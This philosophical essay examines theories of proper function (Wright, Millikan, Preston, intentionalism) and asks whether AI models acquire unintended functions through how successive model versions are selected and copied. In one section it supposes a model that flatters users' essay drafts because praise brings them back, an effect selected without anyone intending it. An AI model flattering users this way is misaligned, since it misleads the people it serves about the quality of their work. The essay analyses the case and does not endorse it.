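# Do AI models acquire functions from how they are copied and selected?

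## What a proper function is, and why AI models raise the question

The proper function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, so if it can't do that, something is wrong with it. Hearts are supposed to pump blood, and can openers are supposed to open cans. Philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true. For artifacts, or things people make, the usual answer is that somebody intended them to do that job. A rival answer is historical. It holds that an artifact's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led people to copy them, regardless of what any designer or user had in mind. Companies now produce AI models in series, each drawing on the last, and they keep some versions and drop others. If the historical answer is right about can openers, AI models might also have functions for the same reason, including some that nobody intended.

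A kitchen knife is supposed to cut, and cutting is its proper function. When someone uses it to turn a screw, turning screws is a system function, which is the part a thing actually plays in some larger system or use, whatever its history. The knife also glints in the light, which is a mere effect because nothing depends on it. If somebody hangs the knife in an orchard to scare birds, glinting becomes a system function too. Most household objects have many occasional uses like these. *Doing Things with Things*, a book on the design and use of everyday objects, lists some for the spoon, including percussion instrument, planting tool and opener for cocoa tins.

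A blunt knife is a bad knife because cutting is its proper function. A knife that is too thick to turn a particular screw, or too matt to glint, isn't bad for that reason. Only a proper function sets a standard that a particular knife can fail to meet, and without such a standard nothing could count as a malfunction. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives the example of a spoon with a hole in it, which is a lousy spoon but still a decent pot scrubber. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds that being defective is different from being a borderline case. A monograph may be only a borderline book, but that doesn't make it a defective one. A can opener that won't open a can is still fully a can opener, so its owner can complain that it doesn't do what it is supposed to do.

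Philosophers call a standard of this sort a norm, which can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers who build theories of the mind on such functions treat the norms as descriptive. A function does not by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. For example, a thumbscrew that doesn't hurt is defective, but nobody ought to fix it. Likewise, if an AI model turned out to have the function of keeping people typing, that would not be a reason to want it to succeed.

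What a thing is for can differ from what people mostly do with it. Eaton cites a survey in which three in ten paper clips went missing and only one in ten ever held papers together, yet paper clips are still for holding papers together. Likewise, the fire extinguisher in her kitchen is for putting out fires, though it has never put one out. Defining a thing's function as what it could do doesn't help, because a broken thing can't do it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse accepts that a broken artifact has no function until somebody repairs it. Eaton's reply seems right. Repairing a thing restores its ability to do what it is for, so it must be for something while it is still broken.

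None of this counts against system functions, which answer a different question. The idea goes back to *Functional Analysis* (1975), in which Robert Cummins doubted the common assumption that naming a thing's function explains why it is there. On his account, we explain how a whole system does something complicated by listing the simpler things its parts do. In Millikan's example, clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, though they have no purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a software example, the role of a spam filter within an email system. Anyone can find out a language model's system functions by observing what it does, such as drafting letters in one office and answering complaints in another. The drawback is that a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a part that can't do the job no longer has that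 function.

### Intentions, and Wright's formula

The default account of where the standard comes from is intentionalism, which says that an artifact is for whatever its designer, maker or user intends it to do. Eaton calls this the dominant view among philosophers of function when they discuss artifacts at all, and quotes Valerie Hardcastle as saying that anyone who wants to know the function of a microwave oven need only talk to the engineers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander holds that a thing has a function if a designer believes or hopes it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose, even if it has no track record. On this view, someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel a function.

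That may be too quick. If intending is all it takes, the shoe is for hammering just as much as it is for walking, and intentionalists can't distinguish proper function from handy use unless they find some difference between the intentions. Eaton also objects that nobody has explained how a goal in the maker's head could get into the object. This objection looks weak, because an intentionalist can treat function as a relation like ownership. A house belongs to its owner without anything passing from the owner into the bricks.

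Cases where makers guessed wrong are a stronger objection to the view that a maker's intention determines what an artifact is for. Thomas Edison saw his phonograph of 1877 as a machine for dictation, talking books for the blind, preserving the last words of the dying and much else, with music close to an afterthought. He was still resisting the musical use a decade later, when he was going into the phonograph business. Yet phonographs turned out to be for playing music. Manufacturers tried discs of hard rubber, shellac, celluloid and vinyl, and stayed with what suited listeners best. So the inventor's intention doesn't settle what phonographs are for. But the people who chose what to keep wanted machines that play music, so an intentionalist can appeal to their intentions instead.

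The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis that needs no intention from anybody. His article of 1973, as Peter Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, wrote twenty years later, "decisively re-oriented" the debate, and much of what followed refines it. In substance, the function of X is Z if and only if two conditions hold:

- Z results from X's being there.
- X is there because it does Z.

Pumping blood meets both of Wright's conditions for being the heart's function. Blood moves around the body because the heart is there, and hearts are there because they pump. Animals whose hearts pumped lived long enough to have offspring, and the offspring had hearts too. The heart's thumping noise also results from its being there, but no animal has a heart because hearts thump, so the noise meets only one of the conditions. The same is true of the knife's glint. Wright meant the formula to cover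 artifacts as well as organs, and most etiological theories descend from it. These theories (named from the Greek for "cause") fix a thing's function by the causal history that explains why it exists.

The formula gives the wrong answer in some cases. A diseased heart that pumps nothing fails the first condition, since no pumping results from its being there, so the formula gives it no function, even though the idea of malfunction was meant to cover exactly this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. His grip is there because it lets the current through him, so the formula implies, absurdly, that this is what his grip is for. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which in natural selection means an adaptive effect.

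Others changed more, dropping the first condition and replacing the loose "because" with selection, so that a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Millikan objected to the "because" itself. Wright had denied that it comes down to facts such as X having done Z in the past, since X might be there now because of what is true of X now. Millikan replied that he never explained how a present truth could bring about a present state of affairs. Her own theory, which Beth Preston later adopted in part, bases function on a history of copying. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that did pump. The theory also answers an old worry of the designer David Pye, who thought Newton would have noted purposes if things really had them. On the copying view, an object's function comes from its history and isn't an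 extra property in the object that Newton could have missed.

### From training run to successor

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After pretraining, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which isn't yet the same as answering a question.

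Post-training covers the stages after that, in which the developer adjusts the model with examples, ratings and rewards. The model learns to imitate sample answers. People, or other models standing in for them, also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like it more likely. When a computer can check an answer, for example by running tests on code, the result of the check determines the reward.

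Training produces several candidate models, because developers save versions along the way and try different data and different mixes of reward. They test the candidates for skill and safety, perhaps try them on staff or a small share of real users, and pick one. They then release that version by putting it into an app, letting other companies pay for access, or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

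After a developer releases a model, people use it to write essays and code. They rate its answers, renew their subscriptions or let them lapse, and some of what they type and click may go back to the developer as data. Meanwhile, the developer has usually begun work on a successor. The successor may start from the old model's weights, or it may start from fresh weights and reuse the training data, the methods, the tests, or answers that the old model wrote. A model lineage is a series of models in which later ones take weights, data, methods or behaviour from earlier ones. Eventually the developer retires the older model.

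Different people select among AI models or their outputs, for different reasons. A rater prefers one answer to another, a release team prefers one version of a model, and a customer prefers one company's product. None of them bases the choice on everything the model does.

### Could a model have a function that nobody intends?

A user wants an essay from an AI model, and the developer wants a product that sells. The model exists because earlier models won comparisons, passed tests or brought customers back. Could doing these things be a function of the model that neither the user nor the developer intends?

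Suppose people return more often to a model that praises their drafts, although each of them wants a better essay. The developer compares two candidate models and releases the one that gets more return visits, without finding out that praise is the cause. The next model is trained on the released model's answers, and it praises drafts too. The praise brings people back, and it is there because it brings people back, so by Wright's formula that is its function. A later model whose praise didn't bring people back would be malfunctioning, even if the essays got better.

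Some writing on AI has come close to this question. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that a language model's function can change from its original one, as Play-Doh's did. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer then sold it as a toy and refined it with colours and moulds. On this argument, the change required both the children's use and the manufacturer's development. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks what fixes the purpose of an AI system and offers several candidates, without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own counterpart of survival, or the goals of the human and the AI taken as one system. The survival candidate is the closest to an etiological theory, if a model's counterpart of survival is staying in service and leaving successors. Millikan's own examples are organs,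 behaviours, words, customs and tools, so applying her kind of theory to a history of model releases extends it beyond those examples.

"A function that none of them intends" conflates two claims, that no user intends the effect and that nobody at all intends it. Evidence for the first is fairly easy to get by asking users what they wanted or looking at what they typed. But that evidence doesn't show the intentions of the raters, the people who wrote the tests, the manager who chose the version or the executives who set a target for return visits. If the manager in the invented case had known about the praise and released the model because of it, somebody would have intended the effect, and Hardcastle's advice to talk to the engineers would have worked.

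If the manager intended the praise to bring people back, an intentionalist and an etiological theorist can agree that this is its function and disagree only about why. If nobody intended it, the intentionalist has to say that the praise has no such function and is just something the model does, like the glint of the knife. The phonograph and Play-Doh don't separate the theories in this way, because in both cases someone else's intention replaced the original one.

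The invented case raises its own problem, because the developer intended more return visits but not the praise that produced them. It is unclear whether wanting a result counts as intending whatever brings it about. If it does, hardly anything that a company selects by its score is unintended. If it doesn't, unintended functions are possible wherever people select by a score without looking at what produced the score. Showing that such a function exists would then require a record of what the people selecting knew, as well as what the users wanted.

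## How copying gives an artifact its function: Millikan and Preston

On Millikan's theory, a broken can opener is still for opening cans because of the history of copying behind it. She worked the theory out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where defining proper function takes two chapters. Five years later, Millikan gave a rough version with two conditions. An item A has F as a proper function if either of them holds:

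- A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those items did F, partly because of the very features that A copies, and A exists because they did F.
- A is the product of some device that has F as a proper function of its own, and that device normally gets F done by producing things like A.

She wrote that an item must meet one of these conditions to have a proper function, and that meeting one is close to sufficient. A carpenter's hammer meets the condition about copying. Carpenters kept making hammers like the old ones because the old ones drove nails, so driving nails is a direct proper function of the new ones. A new shade of brown on a chameleon's skin meets the condition about production. No chameleon has been that shade before, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding the animal, so hiding the animal is a derived proper function of the shade.

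### What counts as a copy

The 1984 book defines copying, or reproduction, strictly. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, quotes the definition in full. In simpler words, B is a reproduction of A if:

- B has some definite property in common with A;
- natural laws at work in the situation explain why they have it in common;
- under those laws, B would have matched A in this respect whatever A had been like, within some range, and the causation runs straight from A to B.

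One of Millikan's examples is a photocopier. The machine reproduces the shapes of letters, because if a letter on the original had been an R instead of a K, the copy would have had an R too. It doesn't reproduce the whiteness of the original's paper. If both are on white paper, that is only because someone loaded white paper, and the copy would still have been white if the original had been on yellow paper.

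Copying in this sense is defined separately for each property, and likeness alone isn't enough. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. The definition also doesn't mention intentions, so it covers a photocopier or a dividing cell as well as a potter who deliberately copies a plate.

Millikan uses the term "first-order reproductively established family" for things that get the same property by repeated copying from the same model. Two photocopies of one page belong to the same family, although neither is a copy of the other.

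Parents pass on copies of their genes, and one of the functions of those genes is to build hearts. A child's heart isn't copied directly from the mother's, so a scar on hers won't be passed on. Hearts therefore form a higher-order family, whose members resemble each other because copied things, in this case genes, produced them in the normal way. Some artifacts are probably more like hearts than like photocopies. A potter who works from the plate in front of her makes a first-order copy. A factory makes its plates from a mould, and if toolmakers copied that mould from earlier moulds, the plates are related through their moulds roughly as hearts are through genes.

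The copying requirement excludes some things that seem to have functions. MacIntyre's first example is a footpath that forms where people walk, though they intend only to get to the other end. It lasts because it is useful to walkers, who keep using it. But today's path is the same path as yesterday's, not a copy of it, so on Millikan's theory it has no direct proper function. The philosophers Justin Garson and David Papineau would relax the requirement. As Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, they hold that things can also get functions without copying, when a process keeps some members of a population and loses others. If this path survives while paths that lead nowhere useful grow over, their theory might give it a function.

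### How copying becomes a function

Copies inherit plenty of features that do nothing useful, so a history of copying can't be enough to give a thing a function. Millikan's full definition of a direct proper function, which MacIntyre also quotes, says what else the history must contain. Take an item m that belongs to a family of copies and has the family's characteristic feature C. Then F is a direct proper function of m if and only if:

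- some of m's ancestors did F;
- C went together with F across a set of things that included those ancestors and also things without C, and it did so partly because, in the ancestors, having C directly caused F;
- that correlation is part of a legitimate explanation of why m exists, either because it directly caused the copying of m or because it explains why the family spread.

Consider a dinner plate (m) with a raised rim (C) that keeps gravy off the table (F). Earlier plates with rims did this better than flat boards because of the rim. If potters kept making rims for that reason, then that is why this plate has a rim, and keeping gravy off the table is the rim's function. Plates also clink when they touch, as earlier plates did, but clinking is not their function because nobody made more plates for the clink.

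Without the correlation, the definition would cover far too much. In *Biofunctions*, a later restatement, Millikan notes that each stage of any cyclical process helps bring about later stages like it. For example, rain fills the rivers, water evaporates from them, and more rain falls. To have a function, an item must also come from a lineage that survived because a distinguishing trait was correlated with an effect, which requires a contrast with things that lacked the trait. Millikan describes such traits as winning out over actual competitors, although philosophers dispute whether there must have been any.

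The requirement of a lineage also handles another problem case for Wright's formula. Godfrey-Smith describes a small rock that holds up a larger rock in a fast stream. Without the weight of the larger rock, the water would carry the small one away. The small rock is there because it holds up the large one, so by Wright's formula that is its function. On Millikan's theory it has no such function, because it isn't a copy of anything.

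By this definition, the first member of a family has no direct proper function, because it has no ancestors. An item can also have a function that most of its kind never perform. Nearly all sperm fail to reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs, because the few that succeeded are the reason more sperm exist.

Cummins doubted that a thing's function explains why it is there, and his doubt applies to this theory too. He argued that an animal has a heart because of its genes, and that some other organ might have pumped blood just as well. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If natural selection favoured a trait for what it did, then at least some ancestors survived or bred because of the trait, which helped to bring about the animals that have it now. This reply seems right, though it is hardly needed for artifacts. As MacIntyre notes, Cummins himself allowed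 that what an artifact does can explain why it exists, because its effects give people a reason to make it.

### Normal conditions and accidental doubles

A desk lamp that stays dark during a power cut isn't defective. Any theory of function therefore has to distinguish a faulty item from a sound one in the wrong conditions. It can't define the right conditions as those in which the item works properly, because that would be circular.

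Millikan uses an imaginary mouse called Amos to show how hard it is to define the right conditions without referring to the past. They can't be the average conditions in the universe, because those are the conditions of nearly empty space. They can't be the conditions that most mice are in, because if someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, exploding would become normal behaviour for a mouse. And they can't be the conditions that would suit Amos best, because then a world without cats would be normal for him.

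Millikan answers by looking at past occasions when members of the family did F. A "Normal explanation", which she writes with a capital N, is the least detailed account of how they did it. It starts from the structure of the items, adds the conditions they were in, keeping these as uniform as possible across the past cases, and uses natural laws to derive how F came about. Those conditions are the Normal ones. For sperm, they include the presence of an egg, even though most sperm never meet one. An item can therefore fail because it is malformed, or because it is well formed but lacks the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed.

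Many people find one consequence of this reliance on history hard to accept. Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you. The double's heart would beat like yours, but on Millikan's theory it would not have the function of pumping blood, because it is neither a copy of earlier hearts nor the product of anything with a function. On theories that define function only by present abilities, the double's heart has the same function as yours.

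Millikan accepts the result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which competent speakers can mistake for gold. She wants to identify what hearts, tools, customs and actions that have purposes really have in common, as chemists found out what water is, rather than analyse what people mean by "function". Strange imaginary cases are a poor test of such a theory. This defence depends on accepting her aim, and anyone who wants an account of the ordinary concept will still count the double against her. The objection is weaker for artifacts, because many intentionalists also deny that things produced by accident have functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a piece of scrap metal that a cosmic ray turns into the likeness of a stop sign. Lynne Rudder Baker denies that it is a stop sign, because nobody intended it to be one.

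### How a maker's intention fits in

Millikan's account of direct functions does not cover new things. A chameleon's new shade of brown has no ancestors, and neither does a can opener that works on an entirely new principle. Yet we want to say that the shade is for camouflage and the can opener is for opening cans. Derived proper functions account for both cases.

Roloff goes through the chameleon case step by step. The mechanism that rearranges pigment in the skin doesn't have the function of producing brown, or any other particular colour. It has the function of producing whatever colour matches the animal's background. Millikan calls this a relational function, because it specifies a relation and leaves the result open. When the chameleon settles on a particular branch, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of producing the colour of that branch. If it succeeds, the colour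 on the skin inherits the further purpose of the mechanism, which is to hide the chameleon. (The colours may in fact serve partly as signals to other chameleons, as Roloff notes, but that doesn't affect the logic.)

A product inherits only those functions that its producer performs by means of it. Roloff illustrates this with bees that dance to tell other bees where they have found nectar. The mechanism behind the dance has the function of producing a dance that sends other bees in the right direction and so brings in nectar. A particular dance therefore has the functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar, even if no bee has performed it before. It doesn't inherit its producer's functions that are unrelated to the dance. If the dance directs bees to an empty field, its function is still to lead them to nectar.

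On Millikan's theory, human intentions work like the pigment mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she holds that evolution has given intentions a direct proper function, which is to produce whatever will accomplish the purpose someone has in mind. When an inventor sets out to make a can opener, that purpose corresponds to the branch and the gadget to the colour. The gadget is therefore for opening cans, even if it resembles no earlier can opener and never opens a can. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, who claims to have made a very good brake that hasn't worked yet. She thinks he is entitled to call it a brake, and that the joke is that he calls it a very good one.

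Millikan also allows designers' intentions to give tools functions. In a passage of her 1984 book that MacIntyre quotes, she writes that all tools have the functions their designers intended, as derived proper functions. Tools that people have kept reproducing because they worked, such as traditional carpenters' tools, also have direct proper functions. The two usually coincide, and when they don't, the tool has both. If someone uses the tool for something else, Millikan treats that purpose as a function of the user's behaviour and not of the tool. On this account, Edison's first phonograph was for taking dictation, among other things, because he meant it to be. Later phonographs were for playing music, because earlier machines had played it and manufacturers made more of them for that reason. They also had whatever functions their manufacturers intended.

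Garson finds this untidy because, in his view, Millikan first denies functions to anything without ancestors and then needs a second category to restore some of those functions. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing new to the theory. If a mechanism can have the direct function of producing a color match, then on this branch it is supposed to produce this brown, and the brown is supposed to do what matching is for.

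The reply works for chameleons, but for inventors it also needs the premise that natural selection favoured the human capacity to form intentions because intentions brought about what people intended. That premise is plausible, but it is a claim about human evolution and doesn't follow from any definition. Someone who rejects it could still accept Millikan's account of copied tools.

### Preston drops the intentions

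Beth Preston kept Millikan's direct functions and dropped the derived ones. In a 1998 article, she argued that artifacts have two sorts of function and that one theory can't cover both. Her example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the plate. Its proper function is to hold food, because people have reproduced plates for that purpose. But a plate works equally well as a saucer for a potted plant, and a stack of plates can press the moisture out of tofu or eggplant slices. These uses are system functions of the sort Cummins described. Preston doesn't treat the maker's intention as a separate source of function, so she accepts that a true prototype has no proper function.

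Preston dropped derived functions partly because they seemed to apply too widely. In MacIntyre's account of the exchange, she read Millikan as having loosened the notion so much that a thing acquires a derived function whenever something else with a function uses it. Glasses are for correcting vision, and they rest on noses to do it, so holding up glasses would become a proper function of noses, and a nose that let them slip would be defective. Millikan replied that she had never counted such uses as proper functions, and that an artifact gets its derived functions from the people who make it, not from those who use it. If her theory does limit derived functions in this way, the nose example is not an objection to it.

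Preston developed a more general objection to basing function on intention in *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), which Allen's review describes as one long argument against giving intention priority over the artifact. Anyone who derives an artifact's function from an intention has to say whose intention counts, since designers, producers and users may want different things. Most artifacts also come from collaborations in which nobody has a master plan. Preston also thinks philosophers exaggerate how much people plan. Skilled work always involves some improvisation, and a worker who could only follow a plan would fail whenever something unexpected happened.

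Preston's most distinctive argument is that a community that reproduces plates also reproduces the intentions to make them and eat from them. A potter who sets out to make a plate grew up among people who ate from plates, and she learned what plates were for as she learned to use them. The same holds for odd uses. Only somebody who lives among both plates and potted plants is likely to think of putting a plate under a pot. Preston concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the proper function came first, since the same social process reproduces both. She accepts that people have intentions when they copy things, but denies that those intentions start the process or control it from outside.

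An intention's history doesn't prevent it from settling what an artifact is for. An intentionalist can agree that the potter learned from others to want to make a plate, and still say that the plate is for holding food because she wanted it to hold food. The argument does refute the idea that a maker thinks up a purpose alone and then imposes it on the clay. It also removes one reason for treating intention as more basic than history, since most intentions to make plates wouldn't exist without a long history of plates that held food.

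Allen thinks Preston should have given up proper functions altogether. People turn screws with a screwdriver, but they also open paint tins and prop up windows with it, and in his view an artifact is good for anything that anyone can do well with it. Preston explains that such uses are common because people can achieve the same purpose with objects of many shapes, and can use an object of one shape for many purposes. But Allen's conclusion doesn't follow, because a screwdriver with a rounded tip is a bad screwdriver even if it still opens paint tins.

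Crawford Elder reached a similar view of makers while arguing that kinds of artifact are as real as kinds of animal. Some philosophers disagree because they think anything that depends on human minds is less than fully real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elder argues in *Real Natures and Familiar Objects* (2004) that many kinds of both sorts are "copied kinds", whose members share a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function that comes from copying successful examples, and a proper place among other things. For example, each generation of cats inherits whiskers because they helped earlier cats feel their way in the dark, and whiskers do this from a particular position on the body. Floor lamps are also a copied kind, since households copy them from one another because they help people get around in the dark, and they belong in a certain position among the furniture.

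Elder allows that people's intentions play a part in the copying of lamps. But when an artisan makes a lamp, Elder says, its history "shapes his shaping", meaning that his hands follow a pattern that existed long before he started work. Elder goes further than Preston, since he thinks this history operates largely or even entirely independently of the artisan's will. That seems too strong. An artisan can refuse to make a lamp, or make one with two bulbs, and others may copy the change. Elder's theory also has a drawback, which he admits. Neckties don't appear to have a proper function, so they don't form a copied kind, even though people recognise them easily.

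### What remains of cultural selection

Preston came to think that philosophers had been too quick to compare the copying of artifacts to evolution by natural selection. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* (2009) she points out that most accounts of proper function start from biology, so anyone who applies them to artifacts has to find cultural counterparts for the biological concepts. A concept may pick out the wrong functions, in culture or even in biology, as she thinks selection does, or it may have no cultural counterpart at all, as she thinks is the case with fitness. She proposes studying how people actually reproduce and use things.

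The concept of fitness is hard to apply to plates. An animal's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave, but plates don't produce plates, so it is unclear what would count as their offspring. Counting later plates of the same design doesn't help much. A design that breaks easily may sell more replacements than one that lasts for fifty years, so the worse plate could have more descendants. Sales also depend on advertising and the price of clay, which have little to do with how well the plate holds food.

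MacIntyre reports a later argument by Cummins that suggests how selection could pick out the wrong function. Selection usually chooses among variants that already have the same function. All the competing wings in a population let their owners fly, so flying can't explain why one wing is selected over another. Likewise, every plate in a shop holds food, and the customer chooses the blue one. If a plate's function were whatever made it succeed against the other plates in the shop, its function would be to be blue rather than to hold food.

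Millikan can answer that the relevant comparison can be with a bare table rather than with the other plates in the shop. Potters first made plates, and kept making them, because food stays on a plate better than on a table. The blue glaze may still explain why this design outsold another, and someone could reasonably say that its function is to please customers. The plate and its glaze have different functions because different comparisons explain why each is there.

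Another worry is that artifacts may not pass on their features reliably enough for anything like evolution to happen. The philosopher Tim Lewens doubts that anyone has a robust account of how they do it. MacIntyre replies that theorists of cultural evolution such as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have a plausible one, in which technologies change as cultures accumulate and retain some variants over others. But Millikan's definition of function requires only that earlier items did something, that they did it because of some feature they had, and that this helps explain why later items exist. Unlike a theory of technological evolution, it doesn't need a measure of fitness or a steady trend across generations.

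The phrase "cultural selection" is acceptable if it means only that people make more of some things than of others because of what those things did. This modest claim is harder to support than it sounds, because counting copies can't establish it. One has to find out who did the copying, what the earlier items were doing at the time, and whether that affected what people made next. Likewise, a large number of downloads or successors wouldn't show what an AI model is for unless it were also clear which effects had led people to build on it.

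### A plate under both theories

The two theories give the same results for most plates. They also give the same results for most odd uses, because Millikan accepts that things have system functions and, as MacIntyre notes, calls herself a pluralist. The table applies both theories to five cases. Only the dinner plate and the plant saucer are Preston's examples.

| Case | Millikan | Preston |
|---|---|---|
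| An ordinary dinner plate | Holding food is a direct proper function, and also a derived one because the maker intended it | Holding food is a proper function |
| A dinner plate with a hole in it | Still for holding food, and defective | Still for holding food, and defective |
| A dinner plate under a potted plant | Catching water is a system function of the plate, and a proper function of the owner's behaviour | Catching water is a system function of the plate |
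| The first plate with a hollow base for hot water | Keeping food warm is a derived proper function, even if the base leaks | The hollow base has no proper function yet |
| Copies of a dinner plate that a factory makes for use under plants | Holding food is a direct proper function and catching water a derived one | Holding food is a proper function and catching water only a system function, until people copy these plates because they catch water |

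The theories differ only when a maker intends a plate to do something that no earlier plate was copied for. Preston's answer about the hollow base is awkward because it means a leaking base isn't failing at anything. Millikan avoids this problem only by relying on her claim about the function evolution gave human intentions.

On both Millikan's and Preston's theories, an artifact can have a function that no maker intended. For example, a wide rim might make a small helping look generous, so that diners return to inns with wide-rimmed plates without knowing why. Innkeepers reorder whatever plates they have in their busiest rooms, and potters copy those plates. After some years, plates have wide rims because wide rims make helpings look generous. On both theories, this is a direct proper function of the rim, even though the diners, innkeepers and potters were all unaware of it. If a potter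 then noticed the effect and began making wide rims on purpose, her intention would give the rim the same function a second time on Millikan's theory, but would change nothing on Preston's.

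## Where intentions come back in: objections and mixed theories

On both Millikan's and Preston's theories, a wide-rimmed plate can have the function of making helpings look generous even if nobody has noticed that it does. Many philosophers think these theories give history too much weight. A new invention seems to have a function as soon as its inventor finishes it, even though it has no ancestors. Amulets seem to be for turning away the evil eye, even though none has ever done so. And where people decide which things to copy, the functions may come from their intentions rather than from the history of copying.

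### The first zipper

Gideon Sundback's first zipper wasn't a copy of an earlier zipper, but Artiga holds in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that it already had the function of binding the edges of two pieces of clothing. He thinks the same of an early version that failed to close. Sundback could have looked at that version and thought that it didn't work yet, which makes sense only if it was supposed to do something.

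In 2003, the philosophers of technology Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes used such cases to set four requirements for a theory of artifact functions. It should distinguish proper functions from passing uses, allow for malfunction, require some support from a thing's physical make-up, and assign functions to new kinds of artifact. They argued that theories based on reproduction without intention fail on new artifacts, and that only a theory based on intention without reproduction can meet all four requirements. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that theories of that sort, including their own, fail to distinguish proper functions from passing uses. If both criticisms are right, neither type of theory meets all four requirements, and choosing between them depends on which failure is more acceptable.

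Preston accepts that prototypes have no functions. This is less of a problem than it looks. If a factory makes a second zipper because the first one closed a jacket, the second has an ancestor that did the job, so only the first lacks a function. When Sundback's zipper didn't close, Preston can say that his plan failed, but not that the zipper was defective. That seems acceptable for a prototype on a workbench, but less so for a finished product. If a hospital fitted the first implant of a new kind and it stopped after a day, the patient would call it faulty, and it would be strange to answer that the implant had never had a function.

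Millikan can avoid this answer because, on her theory of derived proper functions, the implant gets its function from the inventor's intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that leave out intentions must either deny that failed prototypes have functions or bring in intention ad hoc. Millikan's appeal to intention isn't ad hoc, because the same rule also gives a function to the chameleon's new shade of brown.

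Defenders of copying can also question how many inventions are new. Eaton points out that even famous ones modify something that already exists. About twenty years before Edison's phonograph, a Frenchman had built a machine that recorded sounds but couldn't play them back. Some months before Edison made his, another Frenchman described a machine that would do both, but he hadn't built one. Table forks probably descend from knives by way of two-pronged carving forks. This makes the problem rarer but doesn't solve it, because the first machine to play sounds back couldn't have inherited playback from its ancestors, though it may have inherited recording.

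Appealing to the inventor's intention creates a new problem when an invention is an accident. Eaton mentions that Teflon came from a botched attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. If the maker's intention determines function, the first batch of dye was for treating malaria. An intentionalist can reply that an intention gives a function only to the thing the maker set out to make, and that the dye was something else. But a zipper that doesn't close isn't quite what Sundback set out to make either, so this reply risks denying it a function too. The best version of the reply is probably that the object must have the structure its maker planned, whether or not that structure works. A failed zipper can meet this condition, but the accidental dye doesn't.

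### Charms that never worked

People in many countries wear the nazar, an eye-shaped charm, to protect against the evil eye. Others hang feng shui mirrors to deflect a supposed energy called qi. Neither object has ever had the effect people want. Preston calls these phantom functions, which are functions that a kind of thing seems to have but that no example of it has ever been able to perform.

A theory based on copying has more difficulty with amulets than with prototypes. Amulets have been copied for centuries, but the theory also requires that earlier ones actually did what amulets are supposed to do. Such objects are not rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists talismans, religious artifacts and useless medicines and supplements, and describes denying functions to all of these as much less plausible than denying them to a few failed prototypes. Some everyday gadgets may belong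 on the list too. Artiga reports Preston's example of the bug zapper, which is supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby but may actually increase it.

Preston has changed her mind about these cases. According to Artiga, in 2003 she granted that the intuition is strong but gave it up because no theory can satisfy every demand. She later concluded that phantom functions refute the view that an artifact's proper function is whatever effect explains the reproduction of its ancestors, and proposed a criterion that allows phantom functions to be proper functions. Glenn Parsons defends the older view in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (2019), arguing that it can account for such cases.

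Holm, in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, also prefers Preston's earlier position. He argues that her new criterion can't explain why a thing is supposed to perform its proper function, and that it conflicts with her account of how copies of new prototypes acquire proper functions. A conflict could arise because, if an amulet can have a proper function that no amulet has ever performed, it is unclear why copies of a new device should acquire one only after an earlier device has worked.

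A defender of the copying theory can look for something that amulets really do, and they may comfort the people who wear them. If parents give their children amulets because amulets comforted the parents, then comforting the wearer is a direct proper function, and warding off the evil eye is only what people believe the amulet does. The comfort explains why there are so many amulets, which an effect that never happened can't explain by itself.

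Artiga's example of Oscillococcinum counts against this defence. It is a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10^400. On Artiga's reading, scientists who object that it cures nothing still assume that its function is to cure people, and complain that it can't. But they may simply be denying the makers' claim that it treats illness, which doesn't require any assumption about its function. Anyone who thinks the complaint is about a function can accept Millikan's view, on which the remedy has a derived function of curing people as well as any direct function it has acquired from the effects that kept it on sale.

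Intentions don't account for every phantom function either. Artiga reports Preston's point that people may go on reproducing a charm out of tradition or deference to authority, without intending it to do anything or believing that it can. Suppose a family hangs a mirror by the door only because their grandparents did. If no maker or seller has qi in mind either, an intentionalist has no basis for saying that the mirror's function is to deflect qi. Artiga rightly replies that this objection affects only theories on which the intention must also explain the copying, but that doesn't help the intentionalist when nobody has the intention at all.

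### When people do the choosing

Potters choose which plates to copy, generally for reasons, whereas in nature nobody chooses which hearts to copy. A critic can therefore say that the copying theory is still a form of intentionalism, based on the selectors' intentions instead of the inventor's. Eaton's version of the theory is open to this criticism because, on her view, an artifact succeeds when some members of society value what it does, and makers usually know what they are selecting it for.

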